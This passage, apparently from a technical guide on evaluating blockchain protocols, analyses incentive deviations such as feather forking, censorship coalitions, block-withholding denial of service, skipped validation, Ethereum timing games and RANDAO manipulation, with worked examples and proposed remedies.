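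The threat also has to reach the voters, and they have to believe it. Over 90% of Ethereum's validators already run extra software to sell the right to build their blocks, and Sarenche and colleagues think this software could easily carry the threat. Their analysis is theoretical and assumes that most voters maximise income. They propose that the next slot's voters, rather than the next proposer, decide which votes earn rewards. These voters would sign the votes they had seen, and a vote would earn its reward if enough of them had signed it.

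#### Feather forking

Bitcoin miners can make a similar threat. *Feather-fork*, a post from the Bitcointalk forum, describes a miner who wants to keep a transaction off the chain. The miner announces that it will not build on any block containing the transaction until another block has been added on top. If other miners ignore the threat, the miner soon gives up, so it loses much less than one who refuses the block forever.

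Suppose the threatening miner has 20% of the computing power. When someone publishes a block with the banned transaction, the threatening miner must find the next two blocks to orphan it, and the probability of that is 0.2² = 4%. Other miners therefore lose 4% of a block's value on average by including the transaction. If a block is worth 3.125 bitcoins, they will leave the transaction out unless its fee exceeds 0.125 bitcoins. Oettler's *Feather Forking* points out that the sender can defeat the threat by paying a larger fee.

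A longer boycott makes this harder. If the miner holds out until two blocks have been added, its chance of success rises to 5.3%. The next miner who extends the offending block also risks having its own block orphaned, but it doesn't receive the fee. Rational miners would then avoid the offending block, and the fee might not persuade anyone to include the transaction.

The attacker can strengthen the threat with a bribe. *Bribe & Fork* (2024) describes an attacker who promises to cover the block rewards that other miners might lose by joining its fork. The threat can also target a particular miner's blocks instead of a transaction. The threat fails if more than half of the computing power runs the standard software, which builds on any valid block. An evaluator should therefore determine what share of block producers would have to ignore income for the threat to fail.

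### Can a coalition form for free?

Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, argue that a majority coalition can form without bribes or private messages. One validator posts a public contract on the chain that invites others to sign up and declare their stake. The list closes once the members have enough stake to run the chain (at least half) and the outsiders are few enough that excluding them would look like network trouble. The members then ignore all messages from outsiders. In the model, outsiders' rewards go to the members, so a member with a share v of all stake in a coalition that holds V earns v/V of the rewards.

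A validator who expects the others to sign up will probably get a place by joining and will earn nothing by staying out. Yeo and Zhang prove that posting the contract, joining it and declaring one's true stake form an equilibrium. The proof assumes that validators sign up in a random order, that no validator is too large to exclude, and that everyone knows how many exclusions would be noticed and make the coin's price collapse.

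Validators earn no more on average in this equilibrium. Suppose 100 equal validators all sign up and the list has 90 places. Each has a 90% chance of earning 1.11 coins and a 10% chance of earning nothing, which averages 1 coin, the same as before. Only the validator who posts the contract is certain to gain, because its place is guaranteed. Yeo and Zhang compare this to a tragedy of the commons. They suggest that nobody has observed the attack because small exclusions are hard to notice, real validators aren't fully rational, and a public contract leaves evidence against its creator.

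#### Whales and minnows

Yeo returned to the question in *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, August 2026). The paper divides validators into a few "whales" with large stakes and many "minnows" with small ones, and finds that the attack can leave whales worse off.

For example, suppose one whale has 30% of the stake, 70 minnows have 1% each, and the list has 61 places. The whale has a 61/71, or 86%, chance of getting a place. If it does, the members hold 30% + 60% = 90% of the stake, and the whale earns 30/90 = 33.3% of the rewards. Its average share is therefore 86% of 33.3%, or 28.6%, compared with 30% without an attack. Getting in raises the whale's share by only 3.3 points, because its own stake makes up much of the total among which the rewards are shared, and it loses all 30 points if it is left out. The minnows together gain the 1.4 points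 that the whale loses on average.

Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with the actual distribution of stake on Ethereum and Solana, two large proof-of-stake chains, and a threshold of half the stake. They grouped Ethereum's validators by operator into 10,040 participants. Whales on Ethereum lost on average once the coalition had to include more than 5,781 participants to avoid detection. On Solana, the cutoff was 425 of 1,397. Whales gained if a smaller coalition could avoid detection. The researchers conclude that whales will refuse to join when only a limited number of exclusions can go unnoticed, and that minnows will struggle to launch the attack alone.

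This conclusion is stronger for Ethereum than for Solana. Ethereum's ten largest stakers hold about 55% of the stake, so the rest can't reach half without at least one of them. Even there, the whales have to refuse together to prevent the attack. On Solana the top ten hold about 23%, so the others could easily form a majority. A whale that refuses to join doesn't prevent the attack and may be excluded, so joining is still its best response. A whale could also post the contract itself, which in the example would guarantee it 33.3% of the rewards. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that whales might use bribes or influence to sign up first, and leave that case open.

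Both papers also assume that members receive the excluded validators' rewards immediately, which is not true under Ethereum's rules. If the coalition ignores a validator's block, the slot stays empty and nobody receives the new coins for that block. Missing votes also lower every validator's rewards. The simulations used Ethereum's distribution of stake but not its reward rules. Under those rules, the coalition would lose income at first and gain only if the excluded validators left, as in a discouragement attack.

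### Persuading miners to switch off

Miners can leave more easily than validators, since they only have to turn off their machines. An attacker can encourage them to leave by making mining unprofitable.

*BDoS* (2019), short for blockchain denial of service, describes an attacker who finds a block but publishes only its header. The header proves the block exists, but nobody can check the block without its contents. The attacker then stops mining. If another miner finds a block, the attacker publishes the rest of its own block and forces a tie.

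Suppose the attacker has 20% of the computing power and half of the other miners would choose the attacker's block in a tie (γ = 0.5). A small miner's new block survives only if one of the miners who chose it finds the next block, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. While the attacker holds back its block, mining earns the small miner only 40% of the usual income. If electricity costs more than this reduced income, the miner loses less by switching off. If enough miners do so, the chain slows down or stops, even though the attacker uses no computing power while it waits.

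The attacker loses income too, because it earns nothing while its machines are idle and sometimes loses the tie. *PDoS* (Hu, Han and Ruan, 2026) reduces this loss by having the attacker also withhold blocks inside a mining pool, which keeps paying it a share of the rewards. Whenever the attacker finds a full solution, in the pool or on its own, it publishes only the header. Other miners can't safely build on the header alone, because the attacker can then discard the block's contents, making any block built on it worthless.

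Hu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the only stable outcome is for all the targeted miners to stop mining. They tested the model on Bitcoin data from before and after the April 2024 subsidy halving. The attack needed much less computing power than BDoS, which they consider unsustainable since the halving. They also found that high fees and MEV can make the chain less secure, because the attacker collects more from the pool when blocks are more valuable.

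Hu and colleagues call an attack profitable if the attacker's income exceeds its running costs, whereas an incentive test compares the attacker's profit with what it would have made by following the protocol. Suppose an attacker spends 80 coins on electricity and earns 85 during the attack, but would have earned 100 by following the protocol. It makes a profit of 5 coins but is 15 coins worse off than if it had complied. Such an attack doesn't violate the equilibrium condition, but someone who wants to harm the chain could keep it up indefinitely.

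The model covers only attacks that end before the next difficulty adjustment. If half the computing power stayed off for longer, the protocol would eventually halve the difficulty, and each machine still running would find blocks twice as fast. The higher earnings could turn the attacker's loss into a gain, or bring the other miners back and end the attack.

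## Count the costs and income that the reward rule leaves out

Selfish miners and censors profit by pushing other participants' blocks or votes off the chain. Block producers can also gain without targeting anyone, because a reward rule covers only part of what they do and earn. It usually pays nothing for checking other people's blocks, so producers have an incentive to skip checking them. It also leaves out MEV, which makes it profitable to publish blocks late on Ethereum.

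### Checking blocks

Before building on a new block, a miner should check that every transaction in it is valid. In a message to Bitcoin's developer mailing list, Wilcox (2015) imagined that every miner checks except one. That miner does better than the others because it starts on the next block sooner, while their checks keep invalid blocks rare. Every other miner has the same incentive to skip the checks, and if they all do, nothing keeps invalid blocks off the chain. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

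Suppose a check takes v seconds, a fraction p of new blocks is invalid, and a miner who builds on an invalid block wastes w seconds before finding out. Skipping the check saves more time than it wastes if

v > p × w.

If checking a block takes 10 seconds and accepting an invalid one wastes an hour, skipping the check saves time on average unless more than one block in 360 is invalid. Invalid blocks are normally much rarer than that, because a miner who produces one loses the whole reward as long as other miners check.

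Skipping the check saves only ten seconds, or 1.7% of the ten minutes between blocks, but mining margins are thin. A miner who spends 95 coins to earn 100 keeps 5, so 1.7 extra coins raise that profit by a third. The gain lasts only while other miners are slower. If everyone skips the check, the difficulty rises until nobody earns more than before, but the risk remains.

#### The forks of July 2015

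In July 2015 Bitcoin tightened its signature format rules through a soft fork. Upgraded miners were to reject old-style blocks once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks carried the new version number. The chain reached that point early on 4 July, and soon afterwards, as expected, a small miner who had not upgraded produced an old-style block. The other miners should have ignored it.

However, miners with about half of the network's computing power were extending blocks without fully checking them, although they had signalled that they would enforce the new rules. They built on the invalid block, and their branch grew to six blocks in an hour and forty minutes before the valid chain overtook it. A second invalid branch, of three blocks, followed the next day. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, both forks happened because miners built on blocks they had not properly validated.

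Several large miners lost more than $50,000 in income. Lightweight wallets, which rely on miners to check blocks, could show payments as confirmed when they were not. Their users were advised to wait for 30 more blocks than usual, or about five hours.

Bitcoin developer Todd (2015) explained that miners were running custom software that extended the longest chain they knew of, even if they had not verified its blocks. This saved them between a few seconds and tens of seconds. Garzik (2015) replied to Wilcox in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* that the miners with invalid blocks had already lost income because of them.

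That punishment was mild, because the two forks lasted three and a half hours in total. A miner who worked on the invalid branches throughout would recover the lost time in about nine days if they normally saved 10 seconds on each of the day's 144 blocks.

A miner can get most of the saving with less risk by starting work on top of the new block at once while checking it, so that an invalid block wastes only seconds of work. The miners on the six-block branch either never checked the blocks or checked them against the old rules.

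An evaluator can measure the temptation to skip checking blocks by dividing the checking time by the time between blocks. An ordinary Bitcoin block today typically takes a tenth of a second to check, which is 0.017% of a ten-minute interval but 1% of a ten-second one. The evaluator should repeat the calculation with the slowest-to-check block that the rules allow.

### Passing on other miners' blocks

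Bitcoin also relies on its participants to forward each new block to their neighbours. The reward rule doesn't pay for this either. Maeda, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Block Propagation in Bitcoin*, calculate how delays between miners affect each miner's income when accidental forks occur and everyone extends the block they saw first:

extra income = (2D − Dᵢₙ − Dₒᵤₜ) ÷ T

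Here T is the average time between blocks, Dᵢₙ is the average time other miners' blocks take to reach this miner, and Dₒᵤₜ is the average time its own blocks take to reach the others. D is the average delay across the whole network. All three average delays give larger miners more weight. The result is the miner's income above its fair share, as a fraction of that share.

A miner therefore gains if blocks travel slowly between its rivals, because this raises D without changing the miner's own delays. Suppose a miner stops forwarding blocks, so one rival's blocks take a second longer to reach another rival. If each of the two has 20% of the computing power, D rises by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 seconds, and the miner's income rises by 0.08/600, or about 0.013%. Maeda and colleagues prove that miners never gain mining rewards by forwarding others' blocks, and that it is an equilibrium for no miner to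 forward them. Bandwidth costs give miners another reason to stop forwarding.

The gain is tiny, and standard Bitcoin software forwards blocks automatically, so few miners have reason to change that default. Most nodes also don't mine. In the network that Maeda and colleagues simulated, only 1,000 of the 24,000 nodes were miners, and the calculation doesn't cover the other nodes' motives.

When miners extend the first block they see, any miner with less than half of the computing power earns more by sending its own blocks and receiving others' blocks faster, while a miner with more than half earns more by delaying both.

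These incentives depend on how miners break ties. Researchers have proposed other rules to weaken selfish mining, such as choosing the most recently generated block, so that a withheld block loses. Under that rule, a miner gains by receiving a rival's blocks faster only if the rival is larger. The rule of extending the first block seen gives the strongest incentive to invest in fast connections and costs small, badly connected miners the most. Maeda and colleagues checked their formulas against a more detailed model and found errors of at most 4.1%, but they did not count actual rewards in long simulations.

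### Publishing late

On Ethereum, a proposer should publish its block at the start of its twelve-second slot. Validators assigned to the slot vote as soon as they see a valid block, or four seconds into the slot if none has arrived. A proposer that waits can include more transactions and profit from later price changes on other exchanges. Most proposers sell the right to build their blocks, and builders bid more as the slot goes on. Delaying a block to collect this extra income is called a timing game.

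A Bitcoin miner who waits may lose the block to a rival who finds one first, but an Ethereum proposer has no rival in its slot and can wait as long as enough validators see its block before they vote. The next proposer's block temporarily counts as if it had an extra 40% of a slot's votes, so it can replace a block that has less than 40%. Standard software replaces a block only if it has less than 20%, but a cautious proposer aims for at least 40%.

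A proposer can even gain by publishing nothing, because skipping a block changes the random numbers used to choose later proposers. A later section covers this.

#### How long to wait

Let R be the protocol's reward for the block, V the MEV and fees available at the start of the slot, g the extra income per second of waiting, and P(d) the probability that a block published d seconds late stays on the chain. The proposer chooses d to maximise

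(R + V + g × d) × P(d).

*Let Leaders Play Games* (Rasheed M, Desai and Gujar, 2026) uses the same formula without R, on the grounds that waiting doesn't change the protocol's reward. But a proposer whose block fails also loses R, so leaving it out makes the best delay look longer than it is.

P(d) can fall sharply. In the model by Rasheed M and colleagues, a block needs votes from 85 of 127 voters, and each voter independently receives the block in time with the same probability. If that probability is 80%, the block succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, but at 60% it succeeds only about 7% of the time.

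As an invented example, suppose R is 0.032 ether, V is 0.048 and waiting adds 0.004 per second.

| Delay (invented figures) | Value of block (ether) | Chance it stays on the chain | Expected income (ether) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.080 | 99.8% | 0.0798 |
| 1 second | 0.084 | 99.7% | 0.0837 |
| 2 seconds | 0.088 | 99.5% | 0.0876 |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.090 | 98.5% | 0.0887 |
| 3 seconds | 0.092 | 95% | 0.0874 |
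| 3.5 seconds | 0.094 | 75% | 0.0705 |

The best of these delays is 2.5 seconds, which earns 11% more than publishing on time. Waiting longer increases expected income as long as the block's value rises by a larger percentage than its chance of survival falls. Between 2.5 and 3 seconds, the value rises by 2.2% but the chance of survival falls by 3.6%.

#### What proposers have done

In early 2023 proposers had an incentive to delay their blocks but were not yet acting on it. *Time is Money* (Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh and colleagues, 2023) examined builders' bids from March and April of that year and found that each second of waiting added about 0.0065 ether to the value of a bid. The median winning bid was signed 774 milliseconds into the slot, but the researchers attributed most of the delay to slow signing procedures. Blocks signed within two seconds received almost all the votes, and the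 share fell steeply for blocks signed later.

Öz, Kraner and colleagues (2023), in *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate*, reached a similar estimate of 0.0057 ether per second. The median MEV payment was 0.048 ether, while the protocol paid 0.034 ether for proposing a block. Only 28 of the 12,500 slots they examined, or 0.22%, contained an orphaned block, so the gains were large compared with the risk. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues warned that social norms would not hold proposers back for long.

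*On Attestations, Block Propagation, and Timing Games* (2024) reports that by August 2024, Kiln, a large staking company, was publishing its blocks 3 to 3.5 seconds into the slot. About 10% of the roughly 32,000 validators assigned to each of these slots voted for the wrong block and so lost their reward for the head vote, about a quarter of a validator's voting income for that epoch. Validators run by most other operators voted correctly less often when Kiln was the proposer, while Kiln's own did better than average. The analysis could not establish whether Kiln's machines were coordinating, and they may simply be close together or well connected.

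Waiting has since become a standard feature of the software. Bids reach proposers through intermediaries called relays. According to its documentation, *Timing Games*, the relay Aestus delays its replies to proposers so that higher bids can arrive, as do most other relays. Version 1.11 of MEV-Boost, the Flashbots software that proposers use to collect bids, added a setting for timing games.

*An analysis of attestation timings in a 6-s slot*, by the Robust Incentives Group, covers a week of Ethereum blocks from August 2025. In 5% of slots, the block arrived more than 3.3 seconds into the slot. Blocks took less than a second to spread once a relay had published them, so slow connections can't explain most of the delay.

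In January 2026, ethPandaOps' *Timing Games* (2026) classified 18 of 453 block-producing entities as consistently late, 138 as neutral and 297 as faster than average. The score compares each entity with the average, so more than those 18 (4%) may have been waiting. If everyone waited two seconds, nobody would look late. Late blocks also lost more votes when they carried more blobs, the large packages of data that other networks store on Ethereum. beaconcha.in, a site that tracks Ethereum's blocks, points out that a block can be late by accident.

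*On Proposer Timing Games and Economies of Scale*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, estimates that an operator with 30% of the validators can wait 0.8 seconds longer before publishing a block than one with 5%. This is probably because the larger operator's own validators see the block early and supply much of the 40% of votes it needs. *Timing Games on Solana* (Natale, 2025) reports that the practice raised a Solana validator's rewards by about 1.2%.

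### Why everyone waits

A proposer who publishes 2.5 seconds late collects MEV that would otherwise have gone to the next proposer, so waiting creates no new MEV. The next proposer then has only 9.5 seconds to collect MEV if it publishes on time, or the full twelve if it also waits 2.5 seconds.

Using the figures from the invented example, a proposer's expected income in ether depends on what the previous proposer did:

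| This proposer | Previous proposer was on time | Previous proposer waited 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes on time | 0.0798 | 0.0699 |
| Waits 2.5 seconds | 0.0887 | 0.0788 |

Waiting earns more in both columns of the table, so every proposer who maximises income will wait. But if they all wait, each earns 0.0788 ether instead of 0.0798. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each participant's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The table slightly overstates the harm, because a proposer picks up the transactions from a failed block before its own. Proposers as a group lose only the protocol's reward for the extra failed blocks, about 0.5% of their income in this example. Validators who vote for the wrong block also lose income.

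Voters could in principle stop deliberate delays. A voter gets paid for agreeing with the majority, so if all the others ignored blocks published after a certain moment, each voter would do best to ignore them too. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues prove that any moment in the slot can serve as such a deadline in equilibrium. But a deadline that keeps blocks punctual is only one of many equilibria, and voters cannot tell a deliberate delay from a slow connection.

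According to *Timing Games*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, voters who want to vote correctly may respond by voting later, which lets proposers wait even longer.

Rasheed M and colleagues explain why several simpler remedies fall short. Relays could refuse late bids, but proposers and builders would move to more lenient relays. Penalties for missed blocks would also hit proposers who had genuine network trouble. Paying a block's fees to the next proposer would remove the incentive to wait, but also the incentive to include any transactions.

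#### Rewards that shrink with delay

*Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Babel and Saraf, 2025) proposes paying less for late blocks. It studies "responsive" chains, which move to the next block as soon as enough votes arrive instead of waiting for a fixed slot to end. Waiting hurts everyone more on these chains because it slows the chain down. If everyone's delays lengthen the time per block from half a second to one second, the chain pays block rewards half as often.

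In their design, a block's reward starts at b₀ and falls steadily to zero at the timeout, τ seconds after the previous block. Each second of waiting then costs the proposer b₀/τ and earns it g in extra MEV. Publishing immediately is the better choice if

b₀ > g × τ.

With Ethereum's 2023 figures, g is 0.0065 ether per second and τ is 12 seconds, so b₀ must exceed 0.078 ether. Alpturer and colleagues consider this feasible because Ethereum's total consensus reward per block is much larger. But most of that total goes to voters, and the proposer's share was 0.034 ether in the data from Öz and colleagues, less than half of what the condition requires. To meet the condition, Ethereum would have to issue more coins or move rewards from voters to proposers. Even then, the condition could fail later if MEV grew faster than expected.

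The protocol also has to measure the delay, and it can't rely on timestamps that proposers write themselves. Alpturer and colleagues have every validator report how long it waited for the block. The protocol sorts the reports and uses the one at a fixed position, such as the 67th smallest of 100. A single validator has no reason to lie, because its report affects only other proposers' rewards, but members of a coalition can benefit by reporting zero delay for each other's blocks.

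Suppose 30 of 100 validators do this. The chain needs 67 votes to move on, so up to 33 slow validators may also report a delay that is too short. That makes at most 63 unreliable reports, so the 67th smallest report still reflects the proposer's delay. The protection fails once the coalition exceeds about a third of validators.

For coalitions of two thirds or more, the argument is that enough members would prefer to return to publishing promptly, because validators earn rewards more often on a faster chain. This argument requires the normal time per block to be at most a seventh of the timeout for most validators. It doesn't apply to Ethereum, where slots last twelve seconds however quickly proposers publish. The design also favours well-connected validators slightly more than a fixed reward does, by a couple of percentage points of income in the settings that Alpturer and colleagues tested.

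#### Two proposers per slot

Rasheed M and colleagues instead give each proposer a rival. Their design, 2-Prop, works as follows:

1. The protocol picks two proposers for each slot, and both publish a block.
2. Voters approve every valid block that arrives within four seconds and record which one came first.
3. If only one block gets votes from two thirds of the voters, it joins the chain and its proposer takes the whole reward.
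4. If both do, the protocol picks one at random. The two proposers split that block's income in proportion to how many voters received each block first.

Suppose both blocks are worth 0.080 ether at the start, and waiting a second adds 0.004. If both proposers publish on time and reach equal numbers of voters first, each expects 0.040. If one waits a second and reaches only 20% of voters first, the average value of the two blocks rises to 0.082, but that proposer's share is 0.2 × 0.082 = 0.016. Choosing the block at random still gives a slower proposer a chance to get its block on the chain.

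Rasheed M and colleagues prove that publishing immediately is an equilibrium if both proposers have equally good connections, messages arrive within four seconds, and a block's value at most doubles over those four seconds. They measured far slower growth on Ethereum. For unequal connections, they computed 75 cases instead of proving a general result. In those cases, the slower proposer never waited, and the faster one waited only when the slower one's blocks reached voters around the four-second deadline. The faster proposer then has no real competition, as on Ethereum today.

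Competition also disappears if one operator controls both proposers. Rasheed M and colleagues calculate that an operator with 30% of the stake would control both in 9% of slots, compared with the 30% of slots in which it can play timing games now. This comparison may be too optimistic, because they assume that voters honestly report the order in which blocks arrive. An operator with 30% of the validators could have them all report its own block first, even when it controls only one of the two proposers. It would then start with 30% of the first-arrival votes however late it published, and could wait longer than a small rival.

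## Search by computer for the best deviation

Each test so far starts from a deviation that someone has already described, so a protocol that passes every test may still reward a deviation that nobody has thought of. An evaluator can search all the strategies in a model at once by writing the model as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states a participant can be in, the actions available in each state, and the chance and reward of each outcome. Standard algorithms then find the best action in every state.

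### Withholding blocks as a decision problem

Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, built such a model for a single attacker with hash share α, while everyone else follows the protocol. Blocks reach all miners instantly, so the attacker only has to reconsider its plan when someone finds a block. The state has three parts:

- **a**, the number of blocks on the attacker's private branch since the fork;
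- **h**, the number of blocks on the public branch since the fork;
- **the tie status**, which records whether the attacker can force a tie now, has missed the chance, or has already forced one.

| Action | What the attacker does | When it is possible | Blocks that become final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Gives up its branch and mines on the public one | Always | h for the others |
| Override | Publishes h + 1 blocks | a > h | h + 1 for the attacker |
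| Match | Publishes h blocks to force a tie | a ≥ h, and the others have just found a block | None yet |
| Wait | Keeps mining in secret | Always | None |

If the attacker waits in state (a, h), the next state is (a + 1, h) with probability α and (a, h + 1) with probability 1 − α. After adopting, both counts restart from zero. After overriding, the attacker keeps its a − h − 1 unpublished blocks. After a match, another miner extends the attacker's branch with probability γ(1 − α), and the attacker then earns the rewards for its h published blocks. Sapirshtein and colleagues prove that publishing more blocks than an override requires never helps. They argue less formally that reviving an abandoned branch doesn't help either, so the search needs only these four actions.

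#### Maximising a share

Ordinary MDP algorithms maximise the average reward per step. If the reward is the number of the attacker's accepted blocks, the policy they find will always be to follow the protocol. But the attacker needs to maximise its share of accepted blocks, which is a ratio of two averages and so can't be written as a sum of fixed rewards per step.

The solution is to guess a share, ρ, and test it. The model pays the attacker 1 − ρ for each of its own accepted blocks and charges it ρ for each accepted block of the others. If the attacker ends up with X blocks and the others with Y, its total is

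(1 − ρ)X − ρY = X − ρ(X + Y),

which is positive exactly when the attacker's share, X/(X + Y), exceeds ρ. An ordinary MDP can therefore determine whether any strategy achieves a share above ρ. If one does, the evaluator tries a higher ρ, and otherwise a lower one. Twenty rounds of halving the range locate the best share to within about one part in a million.

The basic selfish mining strategy illustrates the test. At α = 0.35 and γ = 0, the pool keeps 27.6 of every 100 blocks found and the others keep 47.6. The total is +1.3 for ρ = 0.35 and −2.5 for ρ = 0.40. It is zero at ρ = 0.367, the pool's actual share of the blocks kept.

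#### A model small enough to solve by hand

Suppose α = 0.4 and γ = 0, and neither branch may grow beyond four blocks. An attacker that reaches this cap has to adopt the public branch. With ρ = 0.4, each of the attacker's accepted blocks is worth 0.6 and each of the others' costs it 0.4, so following the protocol averages zero. Working backwards from the longest branches gives these values:

| Private blocks | Public blocks | Best action | Next best |
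|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Wait: 0.00 | Adopt: −0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | Wait: −0.72 | Adopt: −0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | Override: 1.20 | Wait: 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | Wait: 0.05 | Adopt: −0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | Wait: 1.60 | Override: 1.27 |
| 1 | 0 | Wait: 0.67 | Override: 0.60 |

For example, when an attacker and the honest miners have two blocks each, an attacker who waits has a 40% chance of finding the next block and overriding with three, for a gain of 1.8. It has a 60% chance of falling behind and adopting the honest chain, for a loss of 1.2. Waiting therefore has an expected value of zero.

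In the last row, hiding a first block is worth more than publishing it, so a miner with 40% of the power gains by deviating. In the second row, the miner does better to keep mining on its own branch when it is one block behind, whereas in Eyal and Sirer's strategy the pool gives up as soon as the public branch is ahead.

#### The optimal strategy

In the full model, the same calculation lowers the threshold for a miner who loses every tie from 33.3% to about 32.9% of the mining power. A miner with exactly one third of the power earns 33.7% of the blocks by using the best strategy. A miner with 47.5% earns 80.2%, compared with 78.3% under Eyal and Sirer's basic strategy, which is therefore close to the best possible in this model.

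Most of the improvement for a badly connected miner comes from continuing to mine on its private branch after it falls behind. A miner with 35% of the power and one private block keeps mining on its branch when the public branch reaches two blocks and gives up at three. With four private blocks, it gives up only when the public branch reaches seven, because it would lose more blocks.

#### What the cap does to the answer

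A computer can handle only a finite number of states, so every such model needs a cap on branch length, and if the cap is too low, the search can miss an attack. If the small model's cap is three blocks instead of four, the attacker must abandon any private branch that reaches three blocks, and the best strategy at α = 0.4 is to follow the protocol. Without a cap, even basic selfish mining would give this miner 48.4% of the blocks.

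Sapirshtein and colleagues used caps of 75 and 95 blocks and solved two versions of the problem. In one, the attacker must adopt at the cap, which gives a lower limit on what a real attacker could earn. In the other, the attacker receives more at the cap than it could have earned by continuing, which gives an upper limit. The two results nearly coincide except when the attacker has close to half of the power and long private branches are common. With 47.5% of the power, the attacker's best share is between 80.2% and 90.5%, even with a cap of 95.

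The assumption of instant communication matters too. Sapirshtein and colleagues prove that if blocks take any time to travel, a miner of any size can gain from some deviation. An accidental fork may leave the miner with k − 1 blocks of its own against k public ones, and if k is large, it should try to catch up instead of adopting the public chain. The result is weak for small miners, because the proof requires k to be about ten for a miner with 10% of the power, and such a miner will practically never have nine blocks of its own in an accidental fork. Sapirshtein and colleagues did not calculate how much miners could gain from delays in practice.

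### Choosing among Ethereum's random numbers

Ethereum picks its block proposers with a random number called RANDAO. Each proposer signs the number of the current epoch, and the protocol mixes a hash of the signature into RANDAO. A proposer's key produces only one valid signature for each epoch, so the proposer can't choose a convenient one. But it can skip its block, which leaves RANDAO unchanged. The value at the end of an epoch determines the 32 proposers for the epoch after next.

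Skipping helps only at the end of an epoch, because an honest proposer who publishes later in the same epoch changes RANDAO with a signature the attacker can't predict. An attacker who holds the last t slots, called the tail, can compute the result of every combination of publishing and skipping before it acts, so it can choose among 2ᵗ lists of future proposers.

Suppose an attacker has 20% of the stake and holds the last two slots. A random list would give it 6.4 of the 32 slots on average. The attacker computes the four lists below, whose slot counts and new tails are invented for this example.

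| Choice | Blocks skipped | Slots in the new list | New tail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish both | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Skip the first | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 − 1 + 1.66 = 7.66 |
| Skip the second | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 − 1 = 7.00 |
| Skip both | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 − 2 + 0.90 = 6.90 |

The score is the number of slots in the new list, minus the skipped blocks, plus the value of the new tail, which gives the attacker more choice next time. For a 20% stake, Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculate that a tail of one is worth 0.90 slots and a tail of two is worth 1.66. Here the attacker should skip its first block, because although this gains no extra slots in the new list, the attacker will again have four lists to choose from.

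An ordinary MDP is enough for this problem because every epoch has 32 slots whatever the attacker does, so the attacker's share of slots is a count divided by a constant. The difficulty is the number of states, since a full description would include every list the attacker might see. Alpturer and Weinberg prove that the state only has to include the length of the tail, from 0 to 32, because the best strategy always picks the list with the highest score. Their program starts with a guessed value for each tail length, finds the best choices, recalculates the values and repeats. It always converged in fewer than ten rounds on a laptop.

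| Stake | Best achievable share of slots | Gain over following the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.048% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.188% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.678% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.452% | 4.8% |

Unlike selfish mining, this deviation benefits an attacker of any size. The gains are small; an operator with 5% of the stake would get about three and a half blocks a day on top of its usual 360. Searching for the best strategy still increases the gain. Benjamin Edgington had analysed a simpler strategy that looks one step ahead. It gives an attacker with a quarter of the stake 3.0% more blocks, compared with 4.1% for the best strategy.

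#### When blocks have different values

The 2024 study counts every block as equally valuable. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, drop this assumption, which makes the number of possible rewards too large for exact formulas. They instead estimate the outcomes from 100 million random samples per state. To get lower and upper limits on the attacker's best income, they treat tails longer than seven in one way that understates it and another that overstates it.

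The results for an attacker with 15% of the stake are:

| How the model values blocks | Gain over following the protocol |
|---|---|
| Every block is worth 1 | 2.66% |
| 40% of a skipped block's value passes to the next block | 2.73% |
| A run of k blocks is worth k√k | 3.24% |
| A run of k blocks is worth k, plus 10 if k is at least 5 | 3.08% |

In the second model, skipping costs less if the attacker also proposes the next block, because it can still collect part of what it gave up. With 15% of the stake, the extra gain is smaller than the study's guaranteed margin of error, but with 30% the attacker clearly gains more, at least 5.1% instead of 4.8%. In the last two models, the attacker earns extra for proposing consecutive blocks. For example, it may need several blocks in a row to distort a price that a lending service relies on. With 30% of the stake, an attacker gains more than 10%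 in the last model.

Alpturer and colleagues describe the two models with runs as illustrations, because income from controlling several blocks in a row is currently weak on Ethereum. Their attacker plans using average block values and chooses its whole pattern of skips in advance, while a real attacker could decide after seeing how much each block is worth. Neither study includes attackers who also fork out other proposers' blocks, though other researchers have studied them.

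#### A penalty for skipping the last slots

The 2026 study also uses its model to test a remedy, which is to slash validators for missing blocks near the end of an epoch. If C is the number of blocks an attacker misses in the last eight slots, and i counts back from the last slot (i = 0), the penalty is

κ × (1 + C/8) × the sum of (8 − i)/8 over the missed slots,

where κ sets the overall size. Missing only the last slot costs 1.125κ, missing the last two costs 2.34κ, and missing all eight costs 9κ. Missing only the eighth slot from the end costs 0.14κ.

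Alpturer and colleagues look for the smallest penalty κ at which the attacker's best strategy beats following the protocol by no more than a small tolerance. This κ rises with the attacker's stake and with the strength of the MEV incentive. They report it only for stakes between 5% and 10%, so their results don't show the penalty needed to deter the largest operators.

The penalty also applies to honest small operators, who accidentally miss about 1–2% of their slots. An isolated miss in a random slot would cost 0.16κ on average, because three quarters of slots carry no penalty. A validator whose connection fails in the last slot would still pay more than under a flat penalty of κ.

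#### Traces on the chain

Manipulation leaves empty slots at the ends of epochs, while accidental misses should occur throughout. Alpturer and Weinberg examined about 125,000 epochs, or eighteen months of blocks, and found that proposers missed 0.95% of slots on average. The rate was higher in the first three slots of an epoch, probably because proposers had little time to react to their assignments. It was also slightly higher in two slots near the three-quarter mark, but it did not rise at the end.

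The data are good evidence against routine manipulation by a large operator. If an operator with 5% of the stake skipped the last slot whenever doing so gave it at least two more slots in the new list, it would skip about 19% of its turns there, which would nearly double the miss rate in that slot. But a much smaller operator could easily go undetected in these data, as could a large one that skipped only a few times when the gain was unusually big.

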